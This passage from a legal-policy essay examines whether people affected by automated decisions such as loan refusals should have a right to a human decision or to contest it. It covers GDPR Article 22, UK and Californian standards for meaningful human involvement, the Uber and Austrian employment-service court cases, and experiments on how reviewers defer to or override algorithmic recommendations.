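A third group of scholars doubts that it matters a great deal whether a person really takes part in automated decisions, a question that defenders and critics of these laws dispute but both consider important. A careless loan officer can harm an applicant as much as faulty software can, and in either case she needs a way to get the mistake corrected. Some of these scholars want the law to secure good decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, while others want it to secure a fair way to challenge bad ones.

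Public opinion may be closer to this view than the surveys suggest. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people found decisions less legitimate when AI played a larger part in them. But their judgments depended far more on whether the data came from a third party's stockpile or was gathered for that decision.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

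Huq notes that people shape every algorithm by choosing what it should predict, selecting the data it learns from, and adjusting it when the results disappoint. If the law required only some human involvement, every system would comply. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person steps in after the machine has classified someone. Huq considers and rejects four grounds for such a right against American public authorities that use machine learning to grant benefits or impose coercion, as in welfare and bail.

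People would have good reason to demand a human decision-maker if humans made fewer mistakes than algorithms. Huq thinks most of the evidence suggests that they make more when the decision depends on a prediction. He cites a study of arraignments for domestic violence which estimated that an algorithm could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20 to 10 per cent. He takes seriously the worry that an algorithm's errors may fall mainly on one racial group, but humans can spread their errors just as unfairly, and may make more of them.

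Huq then considers what the affected person gains from dealing with a human. She may want to take part for its own sake, or to be treated with dignity. He replies that a hurried official who questions a welfare applicant about her failings may humiliate her more than a machine would. Human minds are also opaque, so a human decision-maker may not give her an explanation she can follow. She may also hope that a human will show mercy, but nobody has a right to mercy.

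The argument that a human reviewer may have information the machine lacks is harder to dismiss. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but denies that it justifies a general right to a human decision, because a reviewer who can correct an error like this can also overturn correct decisions. After the Supreme Court freed federal judges in 2005 from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Two studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk predictions less accurate.

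Huq doubts that limiting review to people who lose and then appeal would help much. Those who appeal may be the wealthier or better informed rather than the wrongly refused, and a reviewer cannot easily tell a deserving claimant like Catherine Taylor from an undeserving one, whom he calls Elizabeth. Where the law fixes in advance which facts count, new facts do not change the outcome. If the data leave out something relevant, he would rather correct the data for everyone than correct decisions one at a time.

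Others object that a machine gives no reasons and judges people by what similar people have done. Huq answers that authorities often act without giving reasons, and that an algorithm's designers have settled its reasons beforehand. He sees nothing wrong with using group data for predictions, but accepts that it is a weaker basis for blaming somebody for a past act, since the data would be the same whether or not she did it. By this reasoning, group data would be acceptable in lending, which mostly involves prediction.

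The last ground is the effect on society. Officials may trust machines too readily, and machine learning may make powerful organisations more powerful. Huq thinks frequent audits could deal with the first problem, but doubts that scattered individuals with a right of appeal could do much about the second.

He ends by tentatively proposing a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the algorithm must not rely on flawed data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the detail for later work. He would keep machines away from decisions with a moral element and from cases where the authority can't measure what it wants to know, even indirectly. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines. Lobel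 (2024), in *Automation Rights*, is puzzled that lawmakers' impulse is to require a human despite so much evidence that automation works in fields such as health care and finance.

### Objections to Huq

Huq's evidence about overrides does not fully apply to the right he rejects, because the judges and probation officers used their own discretion and nobody had to show them that the algorithm was wrong. An applicant who appeals may bring evidence that the software never had, such as a receipt. Whether appeals reduce errors depends on who appeals and how good the reviewer is. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and 40 of those 50 appeal along with 100 people whom it rightly refused. A reviewer who judges nine in ten appeals correctly will correct 36 mistakes and make 10 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to 24. If she judges only six in ten correctly,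 it rises to 66. Huq offers reasons to fear the second outcome but no measurements of appeals.

A case from Michigan suggests that the quality of the software matters too. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues recount an audit that found 93 per cent of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but reviewers can apparently improve the results of a terrible system a good deal. The 44 per cent figure also supports Huq, since no sensible agency would have kept such software and relied on reviewers to correct its errors.

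A right to a well-calibrated system also does little for a person whom the system judges wrongly. In statistics, a score is calibrated if, among borrowers given a 10 per cent chance of default, about 10 per cent do default. A lender could achieve that by giving everyone the average rate, but it then couldn't tell safe borrowers from risky ones. Huq asks for more than this, but his standard still applies to the system as a whole. If a bank refused a woman a loan because of a stranger's debt, she would have no claim as long as such mix-ups were rare enough. Huq accepts this and points out that criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions. But those courts let convicted people appeal, so the comparison supports a right to contest decisions.

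Lawmakers can provide for correcting both individual cases and the system as a whole. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* observes that a challenge to a single decision can expose errors that affect many others. Huq concedes in passing that individual review might help diagnose problems. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems, which would suit people who were harmed by the same fault and cannot each afford to challenge it.

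Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to defending machines by listing human failings. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq would reply that he already excludes moral decisions, but these are hard to separate from other decisions. Whoever sets a lender's cut-off, for example, has to decide how many good borrowers the lender may turn away to avoid one default.

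### What a right to contest contains

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, agree with Huq that systems should be regulated as a whole, but they also want an individual right to contest decisions. They model this right on the American tradition of due process, which centres on notice and a chance to be heard. They would apply it to private companies too, whereas Huq deals only with the state.

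Kaminski and Urban sort possible designs along two lines. A law can fix in advance what each side must do, or set a general standard and leave its meaning to whoever judges the dispute. It can also focus on procedure, or give the person a substantive right that determines when she should win. Combining these choices gives four types, which they illustrate with the GDPR, American procedures for removing copyrighted material from websites, American law on disputed credit card bills, and the EU's "right to be forgotten" by search engines.

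The credit card law shows how much a legislature can specify. It lists what counts as a billing error and gives the customer 60 days to object in writing. The card company must settle the matter within 90 days and may not try to collect the disputed sum in the meantime. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a refused borrower the right to contest the decision but does not specify what she has to prove. A fixed rule suits disputes that resemble one another, such as double charges, but it would be harder to list in advance every good reason for overlooking a missed payment.

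A right to contest a decision differs from a requirement to involve a human in who starts the review and what the reviewer sees. A bank clerk who signs off on a score works from the bank's file and on the bank's schedule, whereas an applicant who contests a refusal chooses the point in dispute and can add evidence from outside the file. The two ideas overlap in practice. *The right to human decision* finds that governments from Uruguay to China have endorsed a right to a human decision, and it treats a right to contest as one form of that right.

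*The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* reads contestation as the core remedy in Article 22 and derives a duty of transparency from it. *A Procedural Sedative* ranks explanation among the most important means of contesting AI. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, thinks explanation is not enough. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 can understand why she lost, but she cannot check the score, test what other data would have produced, or gather evidence against it. From 168 legal cases, Stewart concludes that challengers first need access to the evidence, and then a legal rule that entitles them to a remedy on the facts they prove. He finds that contestation fails in five ways, and most reforms address only one of them, opacity.

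This criticism applies to the intelligible explanation that the CJEU required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A borrower who has been refused credit can use such an explanation to correct a false entry, but she can hardly use it to show that the agency gives too much weight to an accurate entry.

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) proposes a scale of more than twenty quantitative criteria to measure the quality of such procedures. The scale could help an auditor compare two banks, but a bank could earn points for procedures that never lead it to reverse a decision.

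### When a machine hears the appeal

Huq wrote in 2020 about systems that predict from fixed kinds of data. A language model can read an applicant's letter, compare it with her file and draft an answer, so it is no longer obvious that only a human can take account of what she says. This strengthens his case against requiring a human, but it also brings automation into the hearing that supporters of a right to contest had relied on to correct automated decisions.

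AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if she agreed. Otherwise, she would revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

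Under this arrangement, the referee only has to sign to agree, while disagreeing takes more work and starts an inquiry. The claimant would still get a hearing and written reasons, but those reasons might not reflect any person's own judgment. Someone who cares only about correct outcomes could accept this if tests showed that the tool ruled better than referees do. Anyone who values an appeal as an independent check would find it harder to accept, especially if the same kind of model made the original decision and is likely to repeat its mistakes.

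### Nine jobs for a human

Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether humans or machines should decide, partly because they disagree among themselves. They complain that lawmakers rarely say what the human is for, which makes it impossible to tell whether she is doing it. They distinguish nine roles, and one person may fill several of them. In a loan department the roles might look like this:

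| Role | What the person does | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors and bias, and allows for unusual circumstances | Information, and power to change the result |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the software when it breaks down | A working override |
| Justificatory | Gives the applicant reasons | Insight into how the software reached its result |
| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person | Time to listen to her |
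| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Power, information, judgement and time |
| Stand-in | Shows that the bank has done something about automation | Only her presence |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Permission to be slow |
| "Warm body" | Keeps her job | Only her presence |
| Interface | Passes information between applicant and software | Knowledge of how to use the software |

An employee who explains refusals well may have no power to reverse them, which is a failure only if her legal role was to correct mistakes. The stated purpose of a human role may also hide another. Professional bodies may say that their members must stay to catch errors when they mainly want to protect jobs. Better software would then meet the stated concern but not the real one. Crootof and colleagues suggest that if a law does not specify the human's role, it should at least require the designer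 to do so. Regulators could reward an honest, well-argued answer with lighter supervision and penalise a misleading one.

The paper criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act on these grounds. The draft's oversight article seemed intended to have humans both correct errors and protect dignity, yet it treated harm to fundamental rights as a matter of product safety. The final Article 14 does not separate these aims either. A bank could therefore give its overseer a dashboard for correcting errors without anyone speaking to an applicant.

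### What the refused borrower could claim

Supporters of a right to contest agree with defenders of human authority that the bank owes the applicant an answer, but they do not mind if software made the first decision. Like the critics, they are suspicious of employees who are there only for show. Huq is closest to Green, who wants public approval before an agency uses an algorithm, because both would rather fix the system than rely on someone to catch its mistakes. Kaminski and Urban have more faith in individual rights.

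This view implies four things for the woman whom the bank refused a loan over a missed payment. The bank must tell her that the missed payment decided the matter and show her the entry so that she can check it. It must consider her reply, such as a letter from her old bank admitting that it failed to make the transfer. Whoever considers the reply must be able to reverse the refusal, and should do so if the letter is genuine and she would otherwise have passed. She also needs a remedy for the harm the mistake caused, which could mean the loan on its original terms, a corrected record at the credit agency, and compensation for any extra interest she has paid by borrowing elsewhere.

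The safeguards in Article 22(3) do not specify when the bank must change its decision. The GDPR separately allows compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, but a bank can mistakenly refuse an applicant without breaching them.

The main weakness of this view is that the right to contest a decision helps only those who use it. A clerk who reads every refusal can also protect people who assume the computer must be right and give up. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making it as easy to object as to apply. They could also require a bank that loses an appeal because of a faulty rule or data source to reopen every other refusal that relied on it.

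## When human involvement counts as meaningful in law

Article 22 does not apply to a bank's loan decisions if the bank can show that a person takes a meaningful part in each one. The bank then needs no exception and does not have to give refused applicants the article's safeguards. Its obligations therefore depend heavily on how much that person must do for their part to count as meaningful.

### The European regulators' criteria

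The word "meaningful" comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data protection authorities, and not from Article 22 itself. Under the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Human oversight counts only if it is more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The controller's data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, should also record how far humans take part in the decision and at what stage.

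A bank can give a clerk authority and competence in advance, through a job description and a training course. But the clerk has to consider all the relevant data for every file, and an inspector will find it hard to tell a year later whether he did.

The guidelines are also less clear about that criterion than they seem. In one example, a decision falls outside Article 22 because a person reviews the software's recommendation and "takes account of other factors". In another, a human only has to decide on an online loan application "based on a profile" that software produced, with no other factors mentioned. If a bank's clerks see little besides the score, the bank would cite the second example in a dispute with a refused applicant, who would cite the first.

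Courts and regulators have mostly looked at how the organisation works. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* covers more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents from 18 European countries, the United Kingdom and the EU's own data protection supervisor. *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) lists what mattered in such cases: the chain of approval, internal policies, and whether staff had learned what to consider beyond the algorithm's recommendation. It is sensible to ask for this evidence, though reporting lines show who may overrule the software without showing whether anyone does.

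### The British and Californian definitions

The United Kingdom has put the regulators' idea into statute. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* and in force since February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The question matters less than in the EU, because British law now allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards.

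The Act also lets a minister decide, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or do not involve a human meaningfully. A future government could therefore declare a very slight check sufficient. The Act already sets a low standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If that standard applied to banks, a bank could avoid the rule by giving a clerk the chance to review each decision, even if the clerk never opened a file.

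For everyone else, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, proposes a much stricter standard in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
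- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person should do all this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. The person must also act before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, so a review after a complaint does not count. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. The organisation should keep a record of what the person did.

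The ICO's example of sufficient involvement is a personnel manager who reviews the data from an automatic clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. This case is easy because the manager can understand everything the system recorded. A credit score is harder to question, and the ICO gives that as the reason for examining profiling critically.

In the draft, the ICO takes the view that if a person sets a simple rule in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, that person has made the decision and the software merely applies it. A British lender might therefore argue that a fixed age limit is a manager's decision, although the Finnish ombudsman applied Article 22 to such a limit. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the ICO took comments on the draft until 29 May 2026 and that a statutory code of practice was to follow.

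California adopted a similar definition in its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology, which the state approved in September 2025. The rules apply where a business uses software to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. According to the American law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), this happens when the business uses the software's output to make a decision without human involvement. Involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer fails to meet any of these requirements, the law firm Kegler Brown explains, the decision counts as made without human involvement. The National Law Review expects fairly senior staff to do the reviewing, because junior employees seldom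 have the required authority.

An earlier draft of California's rules would also have covered software that only helped a human to decide, if its output was a key factor. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, quotes the draft's example of a reviewer who uses a score "as a primary factor" in a significant decision. The agency dropped this provision in May 2025 after broad criticism. A Californian employer can now let a score dominate a hiring decision, as long as a trained person with authority really analyses it and the rest of the file. The CJEU moved in the opposite direction in the SCHUFA case, where it treated a score as a decision because of the weight it carried.

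### Uber and Ola before the Amsterdam courts

Courts have examined a human reviewer's work most fully in disputes between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases. In two, drivers wanted data to show that Uber and Ola were their employers. In the third, four Uber drivers contested the permanent deactivation of their accounts for alleged fraud.

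*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes two employment cases in which the court said little about human involvement. The court decided them on whether the effects on drivers were significant. It held that the drivers had not shown significant effects from Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, or from Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities or allocation of trips. Only Ola's automatic deductions for invalid rides came under Article 22. Ola had to tell the drivers its main criteria for these deductions and the role the criteria played, so that the drivers could check whether the deductions were correct.

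In the deactivation case, Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that a specialised team then investigated, following internal protocols and using its own knowledge and experience. According to the law firm De Clercq, two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court held that this was meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim, without examining what the two employees had done. The drivers had not contested Uber's account, and under Dutch civil procedure a court treats an uncontested statement as proven. Gellert and colleagues thought the result was clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions.

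In a different judgment a month later, on 14 April 2021, the Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed for alleged fraud, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The drivers had complained, in effect, that Uber dismissed them automatically and without proper consideration. We can learn little about human review from this judgment, because Uber had not appeared. IAPP quotes the company's complaint that the default judgment was "automatic and not considered".

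The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had decided three of the four cases solely by automated means. The facts had hardly changed since 2021. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes fraud-detection software that applied dozens of rules. The protocols then required two employees of the risk team to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. On paper, Uber therefore met every criterion in the regulators' guidelines.

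This time the court asked what the employees had contributed, and Uber did not explain how they had influenced the decisions. The team worked in Krakow, while most of the drivers lived in Britain. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by the organisation that brought the case for the drivers, quotes the judges' finding that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber also did not make clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to close the account. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, sums up the problem as Uber's failure to show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change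 the outcome.

The fourth driver lost. Uber had told this driver what the alleged fraud was and said it had held a personal interview before closing the account. Nobody disputed this, and the court found it plausible enough that a human had really intervened. The other three drivers had received messages without details and had no chance to reply.

An interview is good evidence that somebody spent time on the case and had access to facts the software lacked, though it does not prove that the interviewer was open to persuasion. The court's approach still has an advantage over reading protocols, because an interview is hard to hold without a person, while a company can write a protocol without changing what it does.

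Uber maintained that all the decisions had involved human review. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reprints a statement in which the company said the rulings concerned only a few British drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020. When the Dutch regulator fined it in 2026, Uber similarly said it had not permanently deactivated drivers suspected of fraud without human review, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

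In the two employment cases, the appeal court also took a broader view of which effects are significant. It treated Uber's pricing system as a series of decisions, each with financial consequences, that together determined a driver's income. Ola had to disclose meaningful information about its earnings profiles and its "fraud probability scores". Both companies had pleaded trade secrecy, but the court held that this could not justify withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply with the deactivation judgment. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that a court ordered it in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

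The fourth driver lost the argument about human involvement and, as a result, had no claim to an explanation. The Amsterdam appeal court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision applies only to solely automated decisions. This means that when a company adds a real reviewer, the people it judges get a better decision but have fewer rights against it. Metikoš (2023) criticises the court's reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human formally takes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

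### When the human part was enough

The recent ruling that most strongly favours an organisation concerns the Austrian employment service, whose algorithm Green uses as an example of officials hiding behind a "second opinion". The software estimated job seekers' chances of finding work from nine kinds of data, including age, gender, health and care responsibilities, and sorted them into three groups. Those in the lowest group could not get the most expensive specialised training.

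The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, but Austria's highest administrative court set that judgment aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Administrative Decisions*, read the Austrian case and SCHUFA together because both concerned how far a human relied on a machine's estimate. On 1 September 2025, after a second hearing, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service.

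PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that several safeguards convinced the judges. Advisers always interviewed job seekers before assessing their chances. They were trained on what the software left out, such as motivation, debts, housing problems and any qualification beyond its three levels of schooling. They could see a detailed explanation of each result and ask a colleague to check implausible results. They were authorised, and sometimes required, to change the software's result, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. The offices monitored how often advisers changed results, so managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted them.

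The regulator had argued that advisers would defer to the software, and cited expert reports on this tendency. The court answered that there were "no indications" of it, given the instructions and controls. This finding is the weak point of the ruling. In PPC Land's account, the court relied on how the employment service had designed the review, not on any count of corrected results. The system had run only as a voluntary pilot and had stood idle since January 2021, so the judges were partly assessing a plan. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the regulator could still bring an extraordinary appeal.

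Similarly, the Spanish authority's 2021 Caixabank decision held that the bank's profiling fell outside Article 22 because employees used their own judgement on each loan. In both cases the organisation could describe what its staff added, whereas Uber could do so for only one driver.

### A checklist

The three sets of criteria overlap a good deal, and the court cases add a question that none of them contains.

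| Question | EU guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party | Draft guidance of the ICO | California's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer change the decision? | Must have authority | Must have authority and discretion | Must have authority |
| Does the reviewer understand the output? | Must be competent | Must know its logic, limits and risks | Must know how to interpret and use it |
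| Does the reviewer look beyond the output? | At all the relevant data | At the relevant data and factors behind the decision | At any other relevant information |
| Does the review come before the decision takes effect? | Yes | Yes | Implied, since the reviewer makes or changes the decision |
| Does it happen in every case? | Implied | Yes | Implied |
| Can the organisation show this? | Record in the impact assessment | Record of the human's part | Not part of the definition |
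| Has the affected person had a say? | Not a condition | Not a condition | Not a condition |

On paper, the law requires much more than a signature, and critics are wrong to say that any human involvement is enough under these texts. But this requirement applies only to organisations that want to avoid the rules on automated decisions. Those that accept the rules can often let software decide and offer a review afterwards. British law is oddly inconsistent about that review. When the police postpone the usual safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation, they must reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement". The Act requires an ordinary bank to offer "human intervention", without the word "meaningful".

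### Three loan clerks

Suppose a bank clerk gets ten seconds for each file. He has passed the training course and may reverse any refusal, so the answer to the first two questions is yes. But he only has time to read the score, the name and perhaps the sum requested, not the applicant's letter about her missed payment, so the answer to the third question is no under every text.

The bank might reply that ten seconds is only an average, and that the clerk can deal quickly with obvious refusals to save time for the others. At that pace he handles 360 files an hour. If he spends three minutes on each of ten doubtful files, he has half an hour left for the other 350, or about five seconds each. By the ICO's standard, the ten would be human decisions and the 350 would be automated. That seems the right result, and it means the bank cannot use the ten careful reviews to show that its lending decisions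 as a whole are human.

A second clerk has as much time as he needs, but his manager lets him reverse only five refusals a month. He has real authority until he has reversed five, and after that he can only sign. Suppose he reverses his fifth refusal on the 12th. Two women with identical applications could then be in different legal positions if one file arrived on the 11th and the other on the 13th, because he could have reversed only the first refusal.

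Few banks would write down such a limit. A bank is more likely to pay a bonus for speed, or to require a page of reasons for every reversal but only a click for every agreement. The clerk then keeps his full authority but may hardly ever use it. All three texts require that he be able to change the decision, but none covers the extra work or lost pay that doing so may bring him. Arrangements like these are the easiest way to comply in form only. The Austrian employment service did the opposite by watching for advisers who agreed too often.

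The third clerk reads the whole file and decides freely. His involvement counts as meaningful under all three texts, and if he also telephones the applicant, he does what persuaded the court in the fourth Uber driver's case. His involvement still counts if he agrees with the score 97 times in 100, provided he reaches his own view each time. The applicant then loses the right under Article 22 to contest the refusal. She has probably had a fairer decision than the other two applicants, but she has less recourse if the clerk was careless.

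### Time, override rates and proof

None of the three texts sets a minimum time per case, which is understandable because a mortgage takes longer to assess than a €10 phone contract. A regulator could instead require the organisation to work out how long a proper review takes and staff it accordingly. An inspector could then compare that estimate with the system's logs. Guidance for the people who design such reviews may also help. The Dutch data protection authority published a tool of this kind in July 2025, according to Sourcepoint, a privacy software company.

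The texts also do not specify how often a reviewer should disagree with the machine. The EU guidelines come closest to doing so when they refer to an employee without "any actual influence on the result". But a clerk who never disagrees may simply have good software. A fixed minimum rate of disagreement would be worse than none, because clerks could meet it by reversing refusals at random. A more useful test would be to add files with known errors to the clerk's pile and count how many the clerk catches. The Amsterdam court did not ask for anything so precise, but Uber would have had a stronger case if it had produced even a few examples of its team clearing a driver the software had flagged.

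The outcome of a case can depend on who has to prove that the review was real. In 2021 the drivers lost because they did not contest Uber's description of an office they had never seen. Pitane Blue, a Dutch transport news site, reported the unions' objection that this put too much of the burden on workers. In 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court expected Uber to explain what its reviewers did and who they were. The GDPR's accountability principle supports this approach, since it requires controllers to be able to show that they comply. The Austrian court seems to have leaned toward the opposite approach when it found no indications that advisers would defer to the software, although the employment service had at least documented its controls. A refused borrower would do far better under the Amsterdam appeal court's approach, because she has only the bank's letter, while the bank holds the clerk's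 log, his training record and his manager's instructions.

The texts also leave open whether the reviewer may rely on another AI system. Suppose the bank gives its third clerk an assistant that reads each file and writes a summary with a recommendation. He has time, authority and training, and he considers everything on his screen, but if the summary leaves out the applicant's letter, he has not considered all the relevant data and has no way of knowing it. If the assistant evaluates the applicant, the British duty to consider how far a decision rests on profiling would cover it, and the ICO's training criterion would then presumably cover the assistant's limits as well as the score's. In the EU and California, the better reading is that both systems belong to the automated part of the process and the clerk's contribution is whatever he adds to them. He contributes something if he checks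 the summary against the file, but nothing if he only confirms that the summary and the score agree, especially where the same data produced both.

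## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

A reviewer with all the time, training and authority that regulators ask for can still fail to correct the software's mistakes. Green reviewed earlier studies in 2022 and concluded that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms. Later findings are more mixed. Reviewers often disagree with software, but not reliably when it is wrong.

### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

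The experiment closest to the loan example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals in banking and personnel departments would correct an AI that discriminated. The professionals made their choices in the summer of 2023, and the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, came out in 2025.

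A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design. The applicants were played by 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. They added up numbers for five minutes to simulate doing a job. To simulate repaying a loan, they received a small sum to invest, which tripled, and chose how much to send back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

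Next, 1,411 professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

The professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and they trusted the fair AI no more than the generic, discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The grades still affected decisions. Professionals without an AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and also disadvantaged Italians.

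These reviewers often overrode the software, but their overrides did not remove the discrimination, and most reviewers would have earned more by following its recommendations. The stakes were only a few euros, and choosing between two strangers differs from checking a refusal. Still, the result counts against treating frequent disagreement as a sign of healthy oversight.

Thirteen of the professionals also gave interviews or joined workshops. They put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that an overseer be able to disregard an output but does not specify when to do so.

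*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much greater deference. In the study, 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. Participants had four minutes per scenario to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how far these favoured white or non-white candidates. With no AI, or a neutral one, participants chose both groups equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

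The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Wilson and colleagues matched the work histories for quality, so following the AI did not mean choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment shows that human reviewers can follow an AI's biased recommendations when candidates are about equally good, but not that they would reject a clearly better candidate on its recommendation. In lending, the comparable cases are borderline applications, where banks say they most need human judgement.

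### Checking answers from language models

People increasingly review text and figures that a language model has produced, and their job is usually to spot a mistake in an answer that looks finished. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and asked them whether the figure an AI had supposedly read off each table was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models make.

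The reviewers caught 82 per cent of the simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of the figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that could be seen only by applying the accounting rules. A loan clerk would probably show the same pattern. He would notice that the software had recorded an applicant's income as €300 a month instead of €3,000, but might well miss that it had counted a one-off bonus as regular income.

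Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they called one wrong, and they let slightly more errors through than the others. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not suffer (68 per cent with the extra step, 66 per cent without). Even this small amount of typing changed what people reported, and a bank that demands a page of reasons for each reversal imposes a much heavier burden of the same kind. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

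Training may not help as much as lawmakers hope. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, while the other half scored 84.9 per cent. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to read the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

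That gap somewhat overstates automation bias. The trial had no group of doctors working alone, so part of the difference may come from the second group lacking good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. But the doctors had 20 hours of training, far more than most loan clerks will get, and were still not immune to the bias.

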